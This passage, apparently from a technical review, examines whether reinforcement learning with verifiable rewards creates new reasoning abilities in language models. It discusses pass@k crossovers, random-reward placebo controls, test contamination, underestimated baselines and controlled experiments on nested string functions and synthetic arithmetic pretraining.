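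Even if training had changed nothing, some problems would be solved only before training and others only after, because a rare success may turn up in one set of attempts and not in the next. Gains and losses would then be about equal. A split as uneven as 16 to 23 would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the Phi-4 result isn't evidence of a loss. A split as uneven as 48 to 175 would almost never occur by chance.

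Results also differ widely between tasks, which totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL-1.5B-v1 succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its starting model in 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other puzzles, including another version of graph colouring, it kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. The same training run therefore seems to have elicited existing ability on the first puzzle, reduced the model's ability on the second, and possibly created new ability on the others.

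Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000 maths problems twice, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher on a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but at 256 attempts the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Fine-tuning didn't reduce total coverage on any of the six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. However, the fine-tuned model was trained on worked solutions, while the DAPO model only got feedback on whether its own answers were right. The result fits the distillation finding and shows that a 7-billion-parameter model had room to improve on these problems.

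### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would score about 64% on pass@1024. On the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the researchers acknowledge that pass@1024 can be noisy on AIME, but they reply that the same pattern appears in programming, where guesses rarely pass the tests.

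They also read solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME24, after removing problems that a model could guess without working them out, they found a correct argument from the base model for five of six problems and from the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but they rule out guessing as the explanation for most of the base model's rare successes.

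Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless argue that bad reasoning explains the crossover. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) the model writes before it are both correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on ordinary pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct.

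This is a real objection to counting answers alone, but the new measure has its own problems at large K. If a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 50 of its attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of such attempts, the problem has a 64% chance of counting as solved. Correct working must also be complete, so a base model that skips an obvious step can fail where a trained model passes by writing out the same mathematics in full. Yue and colleagues had this difficulty too, and left out one AIME problem because the solution skipped steps.

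Wen and colleagues add a theorem about why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. GRPO samples a group of attempts at a problem and gives each an advantage, (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Let w be the share of attempts with correct working, α the chance that correct working leads to the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect working does. In a large group, the average advantage is

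(1 − w)(α − β)/σ for correct working, and −w(α − β)/σ for incorrect working.

If w = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to 1.42 and −0.16. Training therefore favours correct working on average as long as α is greater than β, which is a mild assumption. But a correct answer reached by luck gets the same advantage as one reached by sound reasoning, and if w is zero there is no correct working to favour. The theorem describes how training makes sound reasoning more common once the model produces some of it, which is compatible with elicitation.

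Programming offers a cleaner test because researchers can run the code instead of judging the model's reasoning, but the evidence conflicts. Yue and colleagues found the usual crossover, while Wen and colleagues cite another team's trained model that kept a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems.

### Longer training and unsolved problems

Another objection is that the models hadn't been trained long enough or on varied enough tasks. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) suggested that earlier runs had often stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Its own run was much longer and still penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, but periodically replaced that reference with a newer version so the model could keep changing. It reported new reasoning patterns on some tasks and lower pass@k on others.

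The first two rows of the table above come from a later test of models trained this way, which four of ProRL's researchers worked on. The second version gained 48 problems and lost 175, so long and varied training let the model solve some new problems but didn't prevent losses. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so these counts show what reinforcement learning adds after distillation, which may be less than it would add to a base model.

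Training for longer helps little if the model never receives a reward. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to get around this. They first record how many attempts a model needs to reach its first correct answer to each problem. They call a problem "frontier" if this takes between 33 and 256 attempts and "beyond" if 256 attempts all fail. A teacher model then writes solutions to the ten problems of each kind that are closest to the model's current limits, and the model learns from these solutions by supervised fine-tuning. Next comes reinforcement learning on problems that are challenging for the model but easy enough to produce some rewards. They run this cycle three times.

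Training that used about 60 teacher-written solutions raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models and three maths tests. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is large compared with any in the studies so far, but it isn't evidence that rewards alone expand what a model can do, because the teacher supplied help that the rewards couldn't. The solutions might contain new methods or just teach the student to check its work and try several approaches, since the teacher's instructions asked for both.

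The argument about all-failed groups applies to each problem separately, so it can't establish a limit on the model as a whole. Training on other problems can still enable the model to solve one it had previously failed, as it did for Qu's small Gemma model.

### Agents that take several steps

When a model can search or run programs, its results can depend on how many steps it may take in each attempt, as well as on the number of attempts. For example, to answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent would normally search for the film, read the director's name and search for that name. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. For each T, the paper uses the same estimator as before, where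 c is the number of successes at that T.

They define a model's capability boundary at T as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training *expands* capability if the trained model's set includes a problem missing from the starting model's set. It *improves efficiency* on a problem if both models can solve it and the trained one succeeds more often on a single attempt. Taken literally, this definition puts nearly every problem in every model's set, as would any definition that doesn't limit the number of attempts. The experiment used 64 attempts in place of unlimited ones.

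Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, which require searching a small set of paragraphs. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning on expert search sequences. Comparison questions need two independent searches, while bridge questions, like the one about the director, need a second search that depends on the first. Maths problems attempted without tools served as a control. The table gives the number solved out of 100, with 64 attempts at each and, for the search questions, up to five rounds.

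| Problems | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the curves crossed in the opposite direction from Yue and colleagues'. The starting model was slightly ahead on one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the reinforcement-learning model took the lead at about four attempts and extended its lead to four points at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's capability.

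The numbers are too small to support that firmly. After training, the reinforcement-learning model solved five bridge questions it had missed before and missed one it had solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. The fine-tuned control gained five points on maths although its training included none, which shows how easily scores move. Separate samples at one, two, three and five rounds all gave a result in the same direction, which makes sampling error a less likely explanation, but they all tested one training run. The evidence for a difference from fine-tuning is stronger. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the reinforcement-learning model missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

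The step budget also mattered less than the film director example suggests. With only one search, the starting model solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions at least once in 64 attempts each. It had only ten paragraphs to choose from per question, and it may have known or guessed some of the missing facts. On comparison questions, its success rate on a single attempt even fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that the score can't fall as T rises, but the proof assumes that an agent can leave extra rounds unused, and this agent evidently behaved differently when it had more.

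Zhai and colleagues explain the gain by saying that training reweights the search strategies the model already had. Both models stopped benefiting from extra rounds at about the same point, and the starting model predicted the trained model's search queries better than it predicted the trained model's reasoning about the results. On the five questions gained after training, the starting model usually found the first paragraph but failed to use it for the next search. Making that step more reliable could be enough to solve a question within 64 attempts, as in the 20-step example, without any new kind of search.

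### What a crossover shows

A crossover shows that training made some problems harder for the model, and that at large k these losses outweigh the gains. The gains can still be substantial, since most of the models in Wu and colleagues' table gained dozens of problems while losing more. If the trained model stays ahead at every k tested, it may have a new ability, or the starting model may need more attempts. A starting model with a success rate of one in 1,000 scores 6% at k = 64 and 98% at k = 4,096, so the conclusion can depend on the largest k tested.

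Sampling settings can also change the conclusion. Yue and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. Suppose a solution depends on taking the less likely of two steps. If the base model gives that step a 20% chance, the temperature lowers it to 9% and top-p keeps it. If the trained model gives it a 10% chance, the temperature lowers it to 2.5% and top-p removes it. The trained model will then fail at every k, even though the probability it gave the step before these settings were applied was half the base model's.

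Yue and colleagues partly tested for this by raising the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as random as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. But more random token choices don't guarantee more varied answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's token choices became more random with training while its final answers became more alike. A fuller test would vary temperature and top-p for both models and compare them at their best settings for each k.

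The difficulty of a benchmark limits how much improvement training can show. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that base models given 1,024 attempts already solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which leaves little for training to add. Wu and colleagues found that problems the starting model had left unsolved made up 3.6% of ProRL-1.5B-v2's successes outside maths and only 0.7% in maths. The share was lower in maths because the starting model had left fewer problems unsolved there, 136 compared with 705 outside maths. The trained model solved 9 of the 136 and 39 of the 705, or about 7% and 6%, so it was no worse at solving new problems in maths.

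Choosing only problems that the starting model has failed leaves more room for gains but biases the comparison. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and would then have a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 1,024. Some problems would therefore look like gains even without training. To correct for this, researchers need to sample the starting model again after selecting the problems, and count as gains only what the trained model solves beyond what the starting model solves in that second round.

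## Ablations of reward, data and test preparation

Sampling the starting model a second time controls for luck in the test. To find out which part of a training run produced a gain, researchers also run ablations, in which they repeat the run with one ingredient removed or replaced and see how much of the gain remains.

An obvious ablation is to replace the reward. Suppose a model's score on a math test rises from 50% to 80% when a checker rewards correct answers, and to 70% in an otherwise identical run that rewards answers by coin flip. The coin flips serve as a placebo because they contain no information about which answers are right. The checker therefore wasn't needed for 20 of the 30 points, and the model must already have had the mathematics behind them. The other 10 points are only a rough guide to what the checker added, because the two runs may have improved the score in different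 ways.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Score after training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 |
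| A particular wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 70.8 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 |

Cutting the data to a single problem, with its correct answer, also made little difference, and training still gained 26.0 points. The order of the two weakest rewards depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the box reward had reached 71.4% and the coin-flip reward 65.0%.

To get the wrong answers, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each training problem and kept the problems where that answer was wrong. Many of these answers are close to the right one, so the solutions that reach them may be mostly sound. The model also has to state an answer clearly to earn the reward.

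The coin-flip result is harder to explain. Most of the rewarded answers may well have been right, but then so were most of the unrewarded ones, and GRPO discourages unrewarded answers as strongly as it reinforces rewarded ones. Gains of 15 to 20 points appeared even when each attempt had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reward, so fewer than 2% of the groups of 16 attempts contained a rewarded answer.

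Shao and colleagues point to a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and let A be the attempt's advantage. For each token, GRPO maximizes

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where clip replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. When A is positive, training stops pushing the token up once its probability has risen by 20%. When A is negative, training stops pushing it down once its probability has fallen by 20%. With random rewards, the pushes cancel on average between these limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. A token that starts at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so any net push it receives is upward. A token that starts at 2% meets its limits at 1.6% and 2.4%. Over many steps, choices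 that were already likely become more likely.

This helps only if the model's likely choices are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's score by 15.0 points without any training. The same words cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama never wrote code on its own, so it had no such habit to strengthen.

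Code can explain only part of the gain. At those accuracies, writing code in 95.6% of answers would raise the score to about 59%, and that rise is less than half of the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. Rewarding any answer that didn't repeat itself also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models, so random rewards may have strengthened several useful behaviors.

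### Disagreement about the cause

The first version of the paper did not settle exactly how random rewards produce gains. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and add that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Other researchers had found the effect less consistent. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards under four algorithms. Scores stayed flat under the two that follow the average effect of the reward without bias. Under GRPO, the score rose with one random seed and fell with another, so a single placebo run can mislead in either direction. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO still drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start, as the clipping account predicts.

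Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping account. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose with clipping off and could fall with it on. Shao and colleagues had found the opposite on average over several seeds, although some of their unclipped runs also improved by chance. Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping part of an update is at most about a seventeenth the size of the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the rest averages to zero, while a small constant push adds up. After about 17² = 289 updates, the accumulated constant push would be about as large as the accumulated rest.

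They propose that the model's strength matters more. A distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards, which shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't gain as much, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no reliable gain when they trained it on harder contest problems.

Their theory of this pattern can explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why the scores rise. If n of G attempts at a problem are correct, a true reward gives the correct attempts a total of n(G − n)/G above the group average. With 12 correct attempts out of 16, that is 3. According to their formula, random rewards lose all of this advantage on average, so nothing is left to make correct answers more likely.

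*Checking the Checkers* (2026), an October review of research on faulty rewards, treats why random rewards work as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The placebo argument doesn't depend on the answer.

### Problems the model had already seen

A model can also score well because it has memorized the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue it. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7, while Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question.

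Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Guessing can't explain the gap of about 50 points between the two models, although some endings are easy to guess, since even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025 problems when given the first 80%.

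*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests whether random rewards work on problems that no model can have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions from integers, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often had many decimal places, so the model almost never got one exactly right, and the researchers gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the true one, the reward is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

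1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

When the true answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,500 earns a reward of about 0.5, and one that is off by 0.1 earns about 0.95. Training used 700 expressions of a given length, and testing used 300 others. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step expressions that faded on ten-step ones, and rewarding errors made performance collapse.

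Memory probably explains a good part of the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory, not mathematical strength, explains the gains, but their control changes more than whether the model has seen the problems. It uses long decimal arithmetic, which is a different task from contest maths, and the untrained model is much less sure of its answers there. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. Memorized answers wouldn't allow this, though the model could still have memorized the method. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memory inside the network, but it assumes that every question the model gets right only after training was leaked, which is part of what it sets out to show.

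To separate the effects of memorization and ability, researchers need tasks that a model is good at but hasn't seen. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the Operation problems from KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither of their two models could complete a truncated Operation problem, but both often solved the full problems within several attempts. Both models were bad at SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The table gives scores in percent after training with each reward.

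| Model and test | Before | Correct | Random | Wrong | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

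Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so random rewards can work without leaked problems and outside the Qwen family. But random, wrong and format-only rewards all raised Llama's score by almost the same amount (8 to 10 points), and the same was true for Qwen on MATH-500 (14 to 17 points). Those gains may come mostly from giving answers in an acceptable form. Qwen's 26-point gain on Operation is harder to explain that way, because the format-only reward raised its score by only 10 points.

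The SynLogic row is the best evidence here that a correct reward can do something a placebo reward can't. It doesn't show that the correct reward created an ability, because a correct reward is also needed to make rare successes common.

### Base models scored too low

Training can also appear to produce a gain because the starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely discussed reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low, and in several the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu attribute the low scores to unsuitable sampling temperatures, prompts without solved examples, and software that missed correct answers in an unexpected format.

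Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while other groups had measured about 64%. With a baseline of 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2 points, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The model trained to put its answers in a box then scores slightly below the untrained model.

One reader commented on the forum version of the audit, *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, that a better test setup might raise the trained model's score by 15 points as well, leaving the gain unchanged. The auditors agreed that someone should retest both models the same way, but said the trained models from the audited papers had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were wrong.

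An appendix to *Spurious Rewards* largely answers the objection. Shao and colleagues tried several prompts on the untrained model, which scored 49.4% with the default, 63.2% with one from another research group, and 68.8% with a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text. When they trained and tested the model with each prompt, the default, the other group's prompt and a third that began "Math Problem" led to similar final scores. A better prompt therefore raised the score before training much more than the score after it, so the gain from training shrank. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found the same with the official chat template, which sharply lowered the base model's score, and much of the MATH-500 gain came from the model learning to cope with that template.

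The filler text contains no mathematics, so the 19-point rise shows how far the default score understated what the model could do. But the filler text isn't a fair baseline, because it scored highest of five prompts on the test itself, and Shao and colleagues found that random text doesn't always help.

### Giving every model the same preparation

The same problem affects comparisons between models. One model may do better on an exam because its developers included more exam-style questions in pretraining, even if neither model has seen the exam itself. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes training every model on the same material before testing it.

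They compared 53 base models from before and after November 2023. For a model with pretraining compute C, they fitted the accuracy

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which scores start to rise above it, α is how fast they rise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number θ is then the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and 17 points on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 exam questions or 600,000 maths problems, θ fell to 0.5 and 0.1 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

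The researchers also produced such a gap on purpose by fine-tuning a random half of the older models. That half then led the other by 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, but the lead nearly disappeared once all the models had the same further training. In another experiment, newer and older models did equally well on the science test ARC when the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. When they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points. Leaked questions should have helped in both versions, so the newer models were probably just better at lettered questions.

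The newer models in these 2024 results may still have learned useful skills in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 600,000 maths problems can teach both mathematics and familiarity with the test, so it may have given the older models those same skills. Testing models after equal preparation measures how well they do after a given amount of practice, not what they can do now.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) shows that the same approach also made rankings more consistent. The researchers ranked 61 models on 24 tests, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model for each test. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two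 tests ranked an average of 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Much of the apparent difference in which subjects each model was good at came from unequal preparation.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieves a similar effect on two maths tests using reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, and without any training data. This is better evidence that the differences came from familiarity, because no one supplied worked solutions that could have taught the weaker models new methods. However, identical training may still prepare models unequally. Shao and colleagues found that an earlier form of test-time reinforcement learning reliably helped Qwen models but often did nothing for others.

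### Controls for one training step

Suppose a laboratory trains a base model by RLVR on 10,000 maths problems, and its score on an established test rises from 50% to 80%. The 50% is a fair baseline because the laboratory had already found a good prompt for the base model. The laboratory then trains three more copies of the base model on the same problems: one with rewards only for format, one with random rewards, and one by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions that the base model wrote. Finally, it gives the base model and the fully trained model a fresh test, written after the base model's training data ended. The table shows invented gains, in percentage points.

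| Format-only reward | Random reward | Fine-tuning on own solutions | Full run, fresh test | Most likely explanation of the original gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 9 | 27 | 28 | The model learned to present its answers properly. |
| 8 | 25 | 26 | 27 | A useful habit that the model already had became more common. |
| 8 | 25 | 26 | 3 | The model recalled old test problems, or the habit helps only on problems like them. |
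| 5 | 0 | 28 | 28 | The model already produced good solutions, and the checker only had to pick them out. |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 28 | Repeated rounds of attempts and correct rewards were needed, and may have created an ability. |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 3 | The model learned something specific to the old test, perhaps from overlapping training problems. |

The fifth row is the only one where training might seriously be thought to have created a new capability. Even then, the laboratory would have to sample the base model many times on the newly solved problems to check whether it could already solve them.

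The fresh test has to be as hard as the old one. In *Spurious Rewards*, training with random rewards and training with rewards for wrong answers each raised scores by about 10 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, the gains from every reward except the one for correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. The older problems may have leaked, or the newer ones may have suited the model less. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

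The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends placebo rewards as a standard control. They are practical for small models. One of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, so running both placebo rewards with three random seeds each would take about six days on the same hardware.

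## Experiments in which the starting abilities are known

A laboratory could run all of these controls on an ordinary model and still be unable to check whether training created an ability, because nobody knows everything the model had already learned from trillions of tokens. Researchers have therefore set up experiments in which they know whether the model had the ability at the start. Some design tasks that need an ability the starting model lacks and find out whether training supplies it. Others hide an ability the model has and find out what brings it back.

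### Nested string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 functions that change a string of letters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The functions have uninformative names, such as func_16, which removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". The researchers showed the model each definition and collected its correct solutions. They then fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did.

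The second-stage problems put one function inside another. For example, applying func_16 to "tiheass" and then reversing the result gives "saehit". The researchers trained the model on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others. The reward depended only on the final string. As a supervised control, they used rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts the same problems, a program discards the wrong attempts, and the model learns to reproduce the right ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

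| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Training on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to 15%. Training on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%. If nesting only required doing each step correctly, that model should have solved about 81% of the two-function problems and 73% of the three-function ones. It did far worse, so it lacked some skill needed to combine functions. In Wang and colleagues' invented algebras, by contrast, practice on single operations was enough to help with longer problems.

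The wrong answers show that the starting model lacked the skill to handle nested functions. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the responses to three-function problems. More than half of the starting model's responses ignored the nesting altogether, and more than a third misunderstood it. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, no response ignored the nesting, and the most common failure was a mistake inside a single function.

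These errors also suggest a less exciting explanation, that reinforcement learning may have partly undone a habit the experimenters had created. Llama had almost certainly seen a great deal of code with nested functions in pretraining. The first stage then gave it about 116,000 examples that each used exactly one function, which may have taught it to expect only one. The design controls what the model knew about each function but not about nesting. Giving the original Llama the definitions and asking it to work out nested calls would help settle this. The poor result of rejection fine-tuning counts against the explanation, because correct examples should be enough to break a simple habit.

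Yuan and colleagues also compared the models over as many as 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, as in most studies of repeated sampling. On harder problems the gap widened, and with five functions it went from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. They take this as clear evidence of a new skill and argue that earlier studies missed such skills by testing on problems the base model could already solve.

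A widening gap is weaker evidence than that. Suppose one model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and another succeeds four times in 100. The gap between their chances of succeeding at least once is 4 percentage points with one attempt and 90 with 1,024, but it nearly disappears by 50,000. The result therefore shows an ability that was out of reach within about 1,000 attempts, which counts as capability creation on that budget.

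The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one answer is 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned two-number Countdown by fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number problems. Further reinforcement learning raised this to about 20% when it used only single string functions, and to 35% when it included nested ones. A model trained on nested functions without the two-number Countdown training failed completely. None of the models had reinforcement learning on Countdown, so they must have learned something more general than how to handle strings. It could be a skill at combining operations, or just a habit of working through every part of a problem.

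### Experiments where models did not learn to combine skills

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with the string experiment. Its models solve chains of arithmetic problems in a finite field (a number system with a limited set of elements), where each answer feeds into the next problem. Models that had seen two-part chains during supervised fine-tuning got much better at chains of three to five parts under reinforcement learning, but models that had learned only the separate skills didn't improve at all.

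The difference may come from how often the models succeeded at the start. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, and their model could already solve about 5% of three-function problems. At that rate, more than half of all groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. In the finite-field experiment, reinforcement learning began with chains of at least three parts, so the models may have had no successes to reward, like Qu's small models.

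Results on school and contest mathematics are also discouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed when one problem needed two of those skills. A possible explanation comes from *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

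### Controlling the pretraining data

A model trained from scratch has no unknown abilities from earlier training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic stories. In a story about a zoo, one step of the solution adds the number of elephants in Cedar Valley, 2, to another quantity, 6, to get 8. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

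Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on one of four ranges of difficulty, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20. On problems of the lengths covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning on any of the four ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points.

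Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the conflicting findings. Like Yuan and colleagues, they argue that studies that found no gain at high k mostly used familiar tests, while studies that found a gain used unfamiliar tasks just beyond what the base model could do. Zhang and colleagues got both results with the same model, which makes this explanation more convincing than a comparison of unrelated studies would.

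It is less clear that solving a longer problem takes a new skill. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora warn that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills with learning to handle longer problems. The zoo problems don't clearly separate the two, because a 15-operation problem uses the same kinds of operation as a 10-operation one.

Still, accumulated errors can't explain why the base model failed. Suppose it solved 10-operation problems only 5% of the time, which would put pass@128 above 99%. If errors at each step were independent, it would solve 20-operation problems 0.25% of the time, and pass@128 would be 27%. The measured pass@128 was near zero, even for a range that started at 15 operations. The model must have had trouble going beyond the lengths it had seen, and reinforcement learning fixed that.

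In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining data used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in the first setting but only the simplest two-operation problems in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve problems there. At 1%, it learned to solve even 20-operation ones. Zhang and colleagues call this sparse exposure, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice with simple problems in that setting.

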